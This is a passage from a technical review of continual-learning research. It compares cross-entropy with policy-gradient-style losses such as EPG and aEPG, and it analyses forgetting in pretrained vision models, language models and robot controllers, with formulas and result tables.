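The first term on the right is a constant, and the second is the clean loss times a factor that is positive when $\eta$ is below $1 - 1/K$. The same model then minimises both the noisy and the clean loss. With 20 classes and 20% wrong labels, the noisy loss is 0.2 plus 0.79 times the clean loss. Ghosh and colleagues extended the result to noise that depends on the class, as when annotators often label ravens as crows. The extension holds if each wrong label is less likely than the right one and some model reaches zero loss on clean data.

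Zhang and colleagues prove the even-noise result again for EPG, with the same threshold and without citing the earlier proof. But the theorem describes the best possible model given unlimited data, and in that case cross-entropy also does well. A flexible network would learn to give the true class a probability of 0.8, which still ranks it first. In practice, a network can memorise the wrong labels in a finite training set. EPG helps because the network usually gives a wrong label a low probability at first, so the mislabelled image contributes only a small gradient. *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness* (2023) gives essentially this explanation, that such losses suppress large loss values, but adds that they still have evident deficiencies in practice.

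One deficiency was known by 2018. According to *L_DMI* (2019), a paper on noise-robust losses, Zhang and Sabuncu showed that mean absolute error performs poorly with deep networks and combined it with cross-entropy to get a better loss. That loss, from *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018), is

$$L_\alpha = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The loss $(1 - p^\alpha)/\alpha$ approaches cross-entropy as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and equals $1 - p$ at $\alpha = 1$. Its pull on the correct logit is $p^\alpha(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the pull peaks at $p = 1/3$, and for the badly predicted tulip it is 0.14, seven times as strong as under EPG.

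### Moving from cross-entropy to EPG during a task

Zhang and colleagues mix the two losses too, but change the mixture over time. Their adaptive version, aEPG, uses

$$L = \alpha_t L_{\text{CE}} + (1 - \alpha_t) L_{\text{EPG}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(6 \cdot \frac{T - 2t}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The share of cross-entropy, $\alpha_t$, starts at 0.998, passes 0.5 halfway through and ends at 0.002. They call the early phase exploration, in which the model learns from whatever surprises it, and the late phase exploitation, in which it settles on what it already half knows. aEPG needs no more computation than cross-entropy.

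Zhang and colleagues train only the head for the first 30 of each task's 50 epochs, so cross-entropy has lost most of its weight by the time the added modules start to train. The paper doesn't state the cross-entropy share at that point, but putting $t = 0.6T$ into the formula gives $\sigma(-1.2)$, or about 0.23. Averaging the formula over each phase gives a share of about 80% while only the head trains and 5% while the modules do.

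In effect, cross-entropy trains the head and EPG adapts the features. Nearly all of the exploration happens while the backbone is frozen, so the experiment doesn't test whether early exploration helps the features.

The exact shape of the schedule made little difference. Linear and cosine schedules performed about as well, and replacing the 6 in the formula with 4 or 8 changed final accuracy by at most 0.3 points on ImageNet-R and on CLRS, the set of aerial images. Fixed mixtures of EPG and cross-entropy did worse than the schedule, but generally did better with more EPG.

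### Results on image sequences

The experiments use the Adam optimiser and otherwise the set-up described earlier for Zhang and colleagues' plain LoRA. They swapped the loss in three methods: plain LoRA, LoRA with the Learning without Forgetting penalty, and LAE, which adds a slowly moving copy of the trained module. These are the final accuracies on ImageNet-R in percent, averaged over five runs:

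| Method | Loss | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | Cross-entropy | 74.8 | 74.3 | 73.2 |
| Plain LoRA | aEPG | 77.2 | 75.8 | 74.1 |
| LoRA with LwF | Cross-entropy | 76.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| LoRA with LwF | aEPG | 78.1 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| LAE | Cross-entropy | 76.1 | 75.4 | 73.9 |
| LAE | aEPG | 78.3 | 76.7 | 75.0 |

Every row improved by 0.9 to 2.4 points, and the runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, so the gains are probably real, though small. Zhang and colleagues write that aEPG beats all seven of their baselines in every setting. This is true of final accuracy, but CODA-Prompt's average accuracy over ten tasks was 81.6%, slightly higher than that of all three methods with aEPG.

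They also tested LAE with three kinds of module on three other sequences. Each cell gives final accuracy with cross-entropy, then with aEPG.

| Module | Food-101, 10 tasks | CUB-200, 10 tasks | CLRS, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 83.2 / 84.7 | 82.7 / 84.1 | 73.0 / 74.8 |
| Adapter | 83.6 / 85.0 | 82.2 / 83.9 | 70.3 / 74.1 |
| Prefix | 82.9 / 84.4 | 80.7 / 81.0 | 68.8 / 71.9 |

aEPG does better in all nine comparisons. The smallest gain, 0.3 points for prefixes on birds, is no larger than the spread between runs. On Food-101 the three modules gain almost the same amount, 1.4 or 1.5 points, so the gain there doesn't depend on how the modules attach to the network.

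Wrong labels widened the gap. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random other classes:

| Loss, with 20% wrong labels | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | CLRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.6 | 79.5 | 67.7 |
| aEPG | 73.8 | 81.3 | 73.4 |

The lead is 3.2, 1.8 and 5.7 points, compared with 1.4, 1.4 and 2.1 in a comparison with correct labels and plain LoRA. This larger lead is the clearest support for the theory, because under the formula, mislabelled images should lose most of their influence. Wrong or ambiguous labels may also explain part of the gain on ordinary data, since any large image collection contains some.

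### Losses that raise or lower entropy

Zhang and colleagues also look at the output probabilities through their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. They found that EPG lowered the entropy faster than cross-entropy and ended at a lower level. (The caption of one figure has it the other way round, but the text, the tables and a later caption agree on lower.)

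Cross-entropy and EPG favor different predictions on ambiguous images. Suppose a set of nearly identical bird photographs is labeled "crow" in 60% of cases and "raven" in 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives crow a probability of 0.6. With EPG, the average reward for a crow probability of $p$ is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, which is highest at $p = 1$, so EPG trains the model to put all its probability on the more common label.

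Other losses are meant to change the entropy $H$ of the predictions. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, which shrinks the loss on well-predicted images. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all classes. The confidence penalty subtracts a multiple of $H$ from the loss. These three raise entropy, and researchers have used them to reduce overconfidence, mostly in networks trained from scratch. The entropy penalty instead lowers entropy by adding $H$ to the loss.

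The table compares their final accuracy in continual fine-tuning with plain LoRA. The two "pull" columns are calculated from the loss formulas for the two tulips in the earlier example, which have tulip probabilities of 0.02 and 0.90. They assume a focal $\gamma$ of 1, a smoothing parameter of 0.1, a confidence penalty of 0.1 and an entropy penalty of 1, all of which Zhang and colleagues tried. The aEPG row uses the mixture when the modules start to train.

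| Loss | Entropy | Pull, badly predicted | Pull, well predicted | ImageNet-R | Food-101 | CUB-200 | CLRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | Raises | 1.04 | 0.02 | 72.4 | 82.7 | 82.9 | 73.0 |
| Label smoothing | Raises | 0.91 | 0.03 | 70.6 | 77.5 | 82.9 | 74.8 |
| Confidence penalty | Raises | 0.99 | 0.08 | 72.4 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| Cross-entropy | – | 0.98 | 0.10 | 74.1 | 83.2 | 83.3 | 74.2 |
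| Entropy penalty | Lowers | 0.91 | 0.34 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 74.8 |
| aEPG | Lowers | 0.24 | 0.09 | 75.5 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 76.3 |
| EPG | Lowers | 0.02 | 0.09 | 75.1 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 74.6 |

All three entropy-lowering losses beat cross-entropy on all four datasets, though pure EPG's margin was as small as 0.3 points. The entropy-raising losses did worse than cross-entropy in ten of twelve comparisons; the exceptions were the confidence penalty, which tied with it on birds, and label smoothing, which beat it on CLRS. Zhang and colleagues' statement that these methods consistently degrade performance is therefore a little too strong. Label smoothing did the most damage. On Food-101, even a parameter of 0.01 lowered the score by about five points.

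The differences in the pull columns explain much of this pattern. With cross-entropy, the badly predicted tulip pulls about ten times as hard as the well-predicted one. This ratio is higher for every loss that raises entropy, reaching about 50 for focal loss, and lower for every loss that lowers it. Accuracy on ImageNet-R separates the losses into the same two groups, with cross-entropy between them.

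The entropy penalty changes the push on the logit of class $k$ by $p_k(\log p_k + H)$, which strengthens whichever class the model already favours, right or wrong. It slightly opposes the correction for the badly predicted tulip and more than triples the push for the well-predicted one. The badly predicted tulip still has almost as much influence as under cross-entropy, at 0.91 against 0.98, yet the penalty beat cross-entropy everywhere and was the best loss on birds. Weakening the hard images therefore can't be the only thing that helps, and strengthening the easy ones seems to help too.

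### Failure from random weights

EPG works only when the model can already predict the answer to some extent. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights for 350 epochs, using fixed mixtures of the two losses. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Share of cross-entropy | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure EPG) | 7.3 | 92.2 |
| 0.2 | 80.8 | 95.8 |
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 95.6 |
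| 1 | 78.0 | 95.3 |

With 100 classes, an untrained network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.01, so the EPG gradient is a hundredth of the cross-entropy gradient and the network fails to learn. With ten classes, it is a tenth of the cross-entropy gradient, and the network learns. These runs used stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale small gradients as Adam does. Giving cross-entropy a 0.2 share of the loss keeps the gradient from becoming too small, and with 100 classes it produces the best result in the table.

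The network's entropy also fell too far and too fast, so it grew confident without being right, which slow learning alone doesn't explain. A feedback loop in EPG could be the cause. An image whose correct class has a probability of 0.10 produces a gradient about nine times as large as one at 0.01, so classes that start with slightly higher probabilities get most of the learning and the rest stay near zero. A network that recognised only seven of the 100 classes would score about 7%. Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy by class, so this remains a guess.

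They attribute this to random networks needing more exploration than pretrained ones. The result also matches, in a new setting, what Zhang and Sabuncu reported about mean absolute error in 2018.

### Whether the gain comes from less forgetting

Zhang and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy causes forgetting because correcting large errors on hard images moves the weights far from their pretrained values. They infer this from the gradient formula. Their tables don't test it, since they report final and average accuracy but neither a forgetting score nor the distance the weights moved.

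The accuracy figures give some indirect evidence that aEPG does not mainly reduce forgetting. If it did, accuracy should decline less over a sequence, and the gap between average and final accuracy should shrink. For plain LoRA on ImageNet-R, that gap was 5.0, 4.9 and 5.5 points over 5, 10 and 20 tasks with cross-entropy, and 4.7, 5.1 and 5.6 with aEPG. aEPG raised accuracy by a point or two throughout the sequence, but accuracy still declined at about the same rate.

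The benefit also shrinks as the sequence gets longer, from 2.4 points over five tasks to 0.9 over twenty, whereas protection against forgetting should matter more when more tasks follow. Both observations fit another explanation, that aEPG produces a better classifier for each new task, for instance because it is less prone to memorise odd images. They don't prove it, since accuracy also declines as the number of classes grows. A forgetting score for each task would settle the question.

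Adam makes the original explanation even harder to accept as stated, because it largely cancels the difference in size between EPG's smaller gradients and those of cross-entropy. At the start of a task, the new head's tiny random weights give every new class nearly the same probability, so the factor $p$ is about the same for every image and Adam cancels it out. The first steps are therefore almost identical under the two losses. Later, the factor differs between images and changes the direction of the batch gradient, because badly predicted images contribute a smaller share, but the typical length of a step need not change. Only measuring the distance could confirm whether the weights stay closer to their starting point under EPG. If they do, the likely reason is that fewer steps go toward fitting outliers.

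### The same loss in language models

*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning language models with cross-entropy and with the loss $1 - p$ in three situations, which differ in how much the model already knows about the subject.

- **The model knows a lot.** Four models, three of them specialised in mathematics, trained on mathematics problems. Averaged over five tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 23.5% with cross-entropy and 35.8% with $1 - p$, and the other three models also gained.
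- **The model knows something.** Four models trained on medical questions. The two losses came out close together. Cross-entropy was ahead on three models, by 0.4 to 2.7 points, and behind on one.
- **The model knows almost nothing.** Four models trained on puzzles that spell out words in large letters made of characters. The score measures how similar the answer is to the right one. Llama-3.2-3B scored 41.9 before training, 40.4 after training with cross-entropy and 7.7 after training with $1 - p$. The other three models also ended below their starting scores with $1 - p$.

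The last case resembles the ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. When nearly every correct answer has a probability close to zero, the loss $1 - p$ produces almost no gradient. A ViT pretrained on the ImageNet classes that ImageNet-R reuses is much closer to the first case, which may be why EPG works there. None of Zhang and colleagues' sequences differs greatly from the pretraining data, except possibly the aerial images in CLRS.

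EPG does not distinguish between two causes of a low probability for the labelled answer. The model may put most of its probability on a different answer, which often signals a wrong label, or it may spread its probability over many answers. Wang and colleagues' own method, DEFT, separates these cases. It uses the generalised loss but recomputes $\alpha$ for every token as the sum of the squared probabilities of all classes. This sum is close to 1 when the probability is concentrated on one class and close to 0 when it is spread over many.

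For the tulip with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the sum of squares is 0.82 and the pull on the correct logit is 0.04. For an image where the model gives 50 classes a probability of 0.02 each, the sum of squares is 0.02 and the pull is 0.91, nearly the same as with cross-entropy. EPG would give both images a pull of 0.02.

DEFT scored 36.6% on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly above $1 - p$, and 60.2 on the word puzzles with Llama-3.2-3B, well above both simpler losses. But cross-entropy beat it on the medical questions for two of the four models, and $1 - p$ beat it on mathematics for two. Wang and colleagues did not test image models, and no experiment yet shows whether the same rule would help a ViT on a sequence of tasks.

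Their study provides little evidence about forgetting either. In one experiment, which they call a stress test for forgetting, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and then tested it on the medical questions. It averaged 43.1% after training with cross-entropy, 44.1% with $1 - p$ and 45.4% with DEFT. But the base model had averaged only 22.8% on the same ten tests before this training. The scores nearly doubled, probably because the base model had not learned to answer questions in the expected form, so the differences between the losses reflect how much the training helped rather than how much the model forgot.

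The main text also incorrectly states that every loss in the family is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. The crows and ravens example shows that this is false for $1 - p$. The proof in the appendix is for a different loss, which has an extra term.

### Entropy minimisation with a forgetting score

One image study does report forgetting for an entropy-lowering loss. In *Universal Incremental Learning*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter and a head on a frozen ViT-B/16. Each task brought an unpredictable number of new classes, new image styles or both. Their method, MiCo, adds the entropy of the predictions, weighted by 0.01, to the cross-entropy and then adjusts the head's gradients in two ways.

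The first adjustment deals with conflicts. For the badly predicted tulip, cross-entropy pushes the sedan logit down while the entropy term pushes it up. When the two gradients for a class point in opposing directions, MiCo looks for a compromise that serves both. The second adjustment evens out the classes, since those with many images produce larger gradients. It scales the gradient of each row of the head by

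$$w_c = 1 - \frac{\lVert g_c \rVert - \min}{\max - \min}$$

where the minimum and maximum run over all rows. If three rows have gradients of length 1, 2 and 5, the weights are 1, 0.75 and 0. The row with the largest gradient doesn't move at all in that step, which is a blunt way of capping updates.

The full method did well. On ImageNet-R, final accuracy was 49.8% with 11.5 points of forgetting, compared with 42.1% and 19.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. That result combines all three changes. The ablation on three other datasets isolates the entropy term:

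| Dataset | Accuracy without | Accuracy with entropy term | Forgetting without | Forgetting with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iDigits (digits from several sources) | 78.3 | 80.4 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| CORe50 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| DomainNet | 46.9 | 49.8 | 11.6 | 16.6 |

The accuracy gains are all smaller than the spread between runs, which was at least three points on each dataset. Forgetting fell by less than a point on the first two datasets, also well within the spread, but rose by five points on DomainNet, which is more than the spread. Adding the forgotten points back puts accuracy just after learning at roughly 58 without the entropy term and 66 with it. With the term, the model learned the new tasks much better but then forgot more of them.

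Focal loss scored 76.0% on iDigits, compared with 81.1% for cross-entropy, with about the same forgetting, although individual runs varied by eight points. This result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

The weight of the entropy term matters more here than the mixing schedule did for aEPG. With the full method on DomainNet, raising the weight from 0.01 to 1 cut forgetting from 15.0 to 11.1 points but also cut final accuracy from 55.2% to 47.3%. Adding forgetting back to final accuracy gives about 70% at the lower weight and 58% at the higher one, so the model forgot less mainly because it had learned less.

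## Large pretrained models that forget little

Some pretrained networks can train on one task after another, with no protection against forgetting, and lose almost no performance on earlier tasks. Researchers reported this for image classifiers in 2021 and 2022, and for robot controllers with billions of weights in March 2026. Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee it, since the ViT that ended at 12.7% after four datasets was also pretrained.

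### Size of the network and of the pretraining set

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained three ViTs and five ResNets on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned each on two tasks in a row. In their main test, each network learned five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer) and then the other five, with a separate head for each task. A ViT with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task, while ViT-B, with 86.7 million, lost less than 0.5%. Over ten CIFAR-100 tasks, ViT-B lost 1.8% per task on average and 2.9% at most.

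The two-task figures are close to a best case. The researchers trained on the second task at several learning rates and plotted accuracy on both tasks at many steps. The outer edge of the plotted points, which they call the forgetting frontier, shows the best trade-offs each network can reach, but finding a point on it in practice requires test images from the old task.

At the best point, the average error on the two tasks fell roughly as a power of the number of weights $N$:

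$$\text{error} \propto N^{-\gamma}$$

For CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ was close to 1, so doubling the network's size roughly halved the error. For ViTs on other datasets, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.31 on photographs of house numbers, where doubling the size cuts the error by only 19%, to 0.99 on flowers. Size helped the ViTs most where the pretrained features already fitted the task. A linear head on a frozen ViT-S reached 97.9% accuracy on flowers but only 31.2% on house numbers. The ResNets don't follow this pattern, since their $\gamma$ for house numbers was 1.06.

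A network can have lower error because it learned better or because it forgot less. To separate the two, Ramasesh and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the pretrained ResNets early, so that these networks were no better on the first task than ResNets trained from random weights. The pretrained networks still forgot much less. Among networks trained from random weights, larger ones did not clearly forget less than smaller ones.

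Low forgetting didn't require an enormous pretraining set. A ViT-S pretrained on a sixteenth of ImageNet-21k (slightly under a million images) lost only about 3% on the CIFAR-10 sequence.

All these networks did forget their pretraining data. This table gives their accuracy on ImageNet-21k in percent:

| Network | After pretraining | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-xS (5.7 million weights) | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
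| ViT-B (86.7 million) | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-26 (14.0 million) | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-200 (62.6 million) | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

Even the largest ViT lost over a third of its ImageNet-21k accuracy after training on house numbers, so its low forgetting across the sequence of CIFAR tasks doesn't mean it retained everything from pretraining.

### Flatter minima

Pretraining may help by leading to flatter minima. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) compared a pretrained ResNet-18 with one trained from random weights, keeping all other settings the same. They removed 267 classes from ImageNet before pretraining so that none resembled the CIFAR-100 classes used in some of the tests.

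The benefit of pretraining depended on how similar the tasks were. On five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, the pretrained network forgot about 7 points. On a sequence of five different datasets (everyday objects, digits, house numbers, clothing and letters), it forgot 38.3 points, compared with 51.5 for the network trained from random weights.

Mehta and colleagues then measured sharpness, a score for how much the loss can rise within a tiny distance of the current weights. On the five-dataset sequence, it was 0.1 for the pretrained network and 2.1 for the one without pretraining. Both networks' weights moved a similar distance from their values after the first task, so smaller weight changes do not explain why the pretrained network forgot less in these runs.

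However, flatness explains only part of the result. Curvature dropped twentyfold, which should have removed most of the forgetting under the quadratic estimate, but forgetting fell by only a quarter. The sharpness score covers only a tiny region around the weights, and training on very different images probably moves the weights out of it.

### Continual pretraining

Forgetting also depends on the kind of training in the sequence. In *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022) continued pretraining three ImageNet-pretrained networks on iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant photographs, in five stages. The ResNet-101 and the ViT learned to classify the species. BEiT, a transformer of similar design, learned without labels by predicting the content of hidden patches. To measure forgetting, they then fine-tuned each network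 on CORe50, the household-object dataset, and compared its accuracy with that of the original network after the same fine-tuning. They also trained a linear head on the frozen features. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Network | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after | Frozen features, before | Frozen features, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, labels | 94.7 | 74.4 | 82.5 | 22.0 |
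| ViT, labels | 90.6 | 77.4 | 91.9 | 48.3 |
| BEiT, no labels | 90.2 | 86.5 | 52.8 | 52.5 |

BEiT lost under four points of accuracy when fine-tuned, while the two networks pretrained with labels lost 13 and 20. Cossu and colleagues conclude that pretraining without labels reduces forgetting, and they found the largest feature changes in the upper layers of the networks pretrained with labels. BEiT also had less accuracy to lose, since its frozen features gave only 52.8% before the sequence began. Networks with 24 layers did no better than those with 12, whereas larger networks did better on CIFAR.

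### Robot controllers with a replay buffer

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers build VLAs on large pretrained image-and-language models. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two VLAs with about three billion weights each, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on sequences of ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a bowl on a stove. For comparison, they also trained three small controllers of 15 to 26 million weights, mostly from scratch.

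All the models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. A replay buffer kept 10, 100 or 1,000 recorded moments from each old task (about 0.2%, 2% or 20% of the data) and supplied half of every training batch. The table shows forgetting in percentage points, averaged over three ten-task sequences. Forgetting is the drop in a task's success rate from its level just after the model learned the task, averaged over all later stages.

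| Model | 10 moments | 100 moments | 1,000 moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 58.3 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 74.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| Small diffusion policy | 78.0 | 52.0 | 10.2 |
| Small transformer | 71.0 | 46.3 | 26.2 |
| Small ViT | 59.7 | 49.2 | 18.9 |

The large models needed far less replay than the small ones. Liu, Kim and colleagues write that the large models often forgot nothing when replaying 2% of the data, but their figures show near-zero forgetting only at 20%. On a fourth sequence with more varied scenes, GR00T forgot 52.5 points with 100 moments replayed per task.

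Without replay, the large models Pi0 and GR00T both forgot most of what they had learned. On one sequence, Pi0 succeeded 91% of the time just after learning a task and then lost 69.6 percentage points. GR00T lost 75.2 points, even though its image encoder and language model were frozen and only the part that produces the movements was trained. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) barely helped either model.

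After training on one further task with a tiny buffer, Pi0 quickly relearned the old task from its full data, regaining its best success rate in 6% to 11% of the original number of steps. In three of four sequences, the small transformer needed more steps to relearn the old task than it had needed to learn it the first time.

Pretraining and model size seem to have different effects. With a buffer of 1,000 moments per task, a version of Pi0 trained from random weights did not forget, but its success rate was 65.5%, compared with 86.3% for the pretrained version. Smaller versions trained from random weights did forget, by up to 11 points. Pretraining therefore mainly improved learning when the buffer was large, and it reduced forgetting when the buffer was small.

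### Robot controllers trained by reinforcement learning

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found almost no forgetting without replay when they trained a robot controller with reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned their main model, the seven-billion-weight OpenVLA-OFT, with a rank-32 LoRA. Training on each task took place in simulation, with a reward only for success. The tasks also came from LIBERO, five per sequence. Before reinforcement learning, training on a few demonstrations had brought the model's success rate to between 56% and 83%.

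They compared eight training methods. The table shows six of them, with final success in percent and then forgetting in points.

| Method | Same bowl, different places | Different objects | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sequence | 56.9 | 55.6 | 83.0 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 / 0.3 | 93.2 / 1.0 | 89.8 / −2.4 |
| EWC | 66.1 / 0.7 | 82.6 / 0.1 | 86.6 / 0.8 |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2 / 0.6 | 88.8 / 4.5 | 88.8 / −0.2 |
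| Slower rate for the backbone (SLCA) | 69.9 / −0.6 | 84.1 / −1.6 | 86.9 / −1.3 |
| Separate LoRA for each task | 79.6 / 0 | 92.4 / 0 | 88.4 / 0 |
| All tasks together | 85.8 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Plain sequential fine-tuning beat every other sequential method, and doubling the training on the weakest task closed most of the gap to joint training. Success on five held-out tasks per sequence also rose by three to six points. Forgetting stayed below two points when the camera position, lighting or task order changed, and with two other VLAs in other simulators. Because there was almost no forgetting to prevent, the protective methods mainly slowed learning.

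Hu and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time on the bowl tasks:

| Change | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Imitation of demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| Network of 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 |

The small network's forgetting score is misleadingly low. The network started at 66.8% and ended at 13.1%, so it lost most of its initial performance and learned little that it could later forget.

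### Testing the explanations

Hu and colleagues attribute the effect of size to geometry. Their argument treats updates as random directions, which in a very large network are nearly perpendicular to the ones that matter for old behaviour. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) had already found that wider networks forget less. To test the idea, Hu and colleagues compared the new task's gradient $g$ with the Fisher values $f_i$ of the pretraining tasks:

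$$E = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

A high $E$ means that the gradient falls on weights that matter for the old tasks. $E$ was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one, but this comparison is unreliable because the researchers first divided the Fisher values by the largest one in each network. Suppose a network has ten weights with equal gradients and a Fisher value of 1 each, so $E$ is 1. If one Fisher value rises to 100, the average without rescaling rises to 10.9, but the rescaled $E$ falls to 0.11.

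The geometry also can't be sufficient, because the same seven-billion-weight model forgot 40.9 points when all its weights were trained. Hu and colleagues measured the size of the weight changes by their nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. LoRA at rank 32 had a norm of 0.48 and forgot 0.3 points, LoRA at rank 512 had a norm of 0.42 and forgot 0.6 points, and full fine-tuning had a norm of 4.31 and forgot 40.9 points. The rank-512 updates used almost as many directions on average as full fine-tuning (303 and 325), so rank can't explain the difference in forgetting. Hu and colleagues point to how unevenly full fine-tuning changed the layers, but its updates were also nine to ten times as large as LoRA's. That agrees with the CLIP experiments, where a low rank helped mainly by keeping the update small.

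Large pretrained models may also forget little because their features are already good and need only small changes. Ramasesh and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 support this, since a linear head on the frozen ViT-B reached 94.9% on the first task, against 99.4% after full fine-tuning. They also found that pretraining separates the classes better. The average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.47 in a pretrained ResNet-101 and 0.91 in one trained from random weights, where 0 means that two classes have perpendicular features. This fits the gradient formulas, in which a new image changes an old class's logit in proportion to this kind of overlap, but it is only a correlation. Hu and colleagues also chose robot tasks on which the model already succeeded some of the time.

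Reinforcement learning raises the probability of rare actions more slowly than imitation does. If the model gives an action a probability of 0.001, imitation pushes that probability up at nearly full strength whenever the action appears in a demonstration. In reinforcement learning, the model must first try the action, which happens about once in 1,000 attempts. The average push is therefore multiplied by the action's probability, the same factor that the policy gradient for image classification applies to each image. As a result, probability can only spread gradually from actions the model already takes.

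The ablation supports this argument, and the 70 points that Pi0 lost when learning by imitation without replay are consistent with it. But Hu and colleagues did not measure how far the action probabilities moved. The limit also applies only to scenes the model sees while practising the current task, so it does not stop updates to the shared weights from changing the model's behaviour in scenes from old tasks. This gap did no harm on the bowl tasks, perhaps because their old and new scenes are nearly the same. But the model that trained all its weights by reinforcement learning forgot 40.9 points even on those tasks.

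### Why the ViT on four datasets collapsed

The table sets the earlier ViT beside the experiments in this section. None of the runs used replay unless the table mentions it.

| Experiment | Trained weights | Optimiser and learning rate | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, cars to birds | Attention matrices, no rank cap | AdamW, 0.001 | 63.3 |
| ViT-B, ten CIFAR-100 tasks | All | SGD, 0.005 | 1.8 |
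| OpenVLA-OFT, reinforcement learning | LoRA | AdamW, 0.00002 | 0.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, reinforcement learning | All | AdamW, 0.00002 | 40.9 |
| Pi0, imitation | Image encoder, plus LoRA elsewhere | AdamW, 0.000025 | 69.6 |
| Pi0, imitation with 20% replay | Image encoder, plus LoRA elsewhere | AdamW, 0.000025 | −0.7 |

Model size doesn't distinguish the models that forget little from those that forget a lot. The two ViTs are the same size but fall in different groups, and both groups include models with billions of weights.

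Task similarity probably accounts for part of the difference. CIFAR-100 contains everyday objects that ImageNet-21k covers well, while telling aircraft variants apart requires new features. Mehta and colleagues found 7 points of forgetting on similar tasks and 38 on different ones. But Pi0 forgot most of its tasks even though they were all alike, each moving one grocery item into a basket.

The two ViTs took steps of very different lengths. Ramasesh and colleagues clipped every gradient to a length of at most 1, so with a learning rate of 0.005 and momentum of 0.9, no step on the later CIFAR-100 tasks could be longer than 0.05. For the other ViT, one AdamW step at the full rate of 0.001 over its 36 attention matrices has a length of about 4.6. Training all seven billion weights of OpenVLA-OFT with AdamW allows a first step of up to 1.7 even at a rate of 0.00002, which may be why such a low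 rate didn't protect it from forgetting.

Replay can offset forgetting caused by the update method. With the same optimiser and learning rate, replay turned Pi0's loss of 69.6 points into a slight gain. The ViT trained on cars, flowers, aircraft and birds had dissimilar tasks, large updates and no replay, so its severe forgetting doesn't conflict with the low forgetting elsewhere.

### Loss of plasticity

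A network can also have the opposite problem and gradually lose the ability to learn. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, trained a ViT-B/16 on 200 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each and recorded its accuracy along the way. Average accuracy was 59.0%, 14.9% below that of a ViT whose weights they reset before every task. The paper doesn't describe any pretraining, and 59% is low for a choice among five classes, so these networks probably started from random weights. The result may not carry over to pretrained ones.

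Sun and colleagues tracked the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of directions they use. Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10, but if one direction holds 91% of the strength and the other nine hold 1% each, it is about 1.6. The effective rank fell quickly in the deeper blocks, where the weights also grew fastest. The small networks that follow attention in each block deteriorated more than the attention layers, and a growing share of their units stopped responding to any image. Freezing the first 11 of the 12 blocks improved accuracy on new tasks.

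Resetting little-used units, a common remedy in simpler networks, hardly helped. Controlling the updates worked better. TRAC, an optimiser that adjusts the step size during training, kept the weights from growing and the effective rank from collapsing. Sun and colleagues' own optimiser, ARROW, changes the direction of each step as well:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(\alpha I + \beta C)^{-1} g$$

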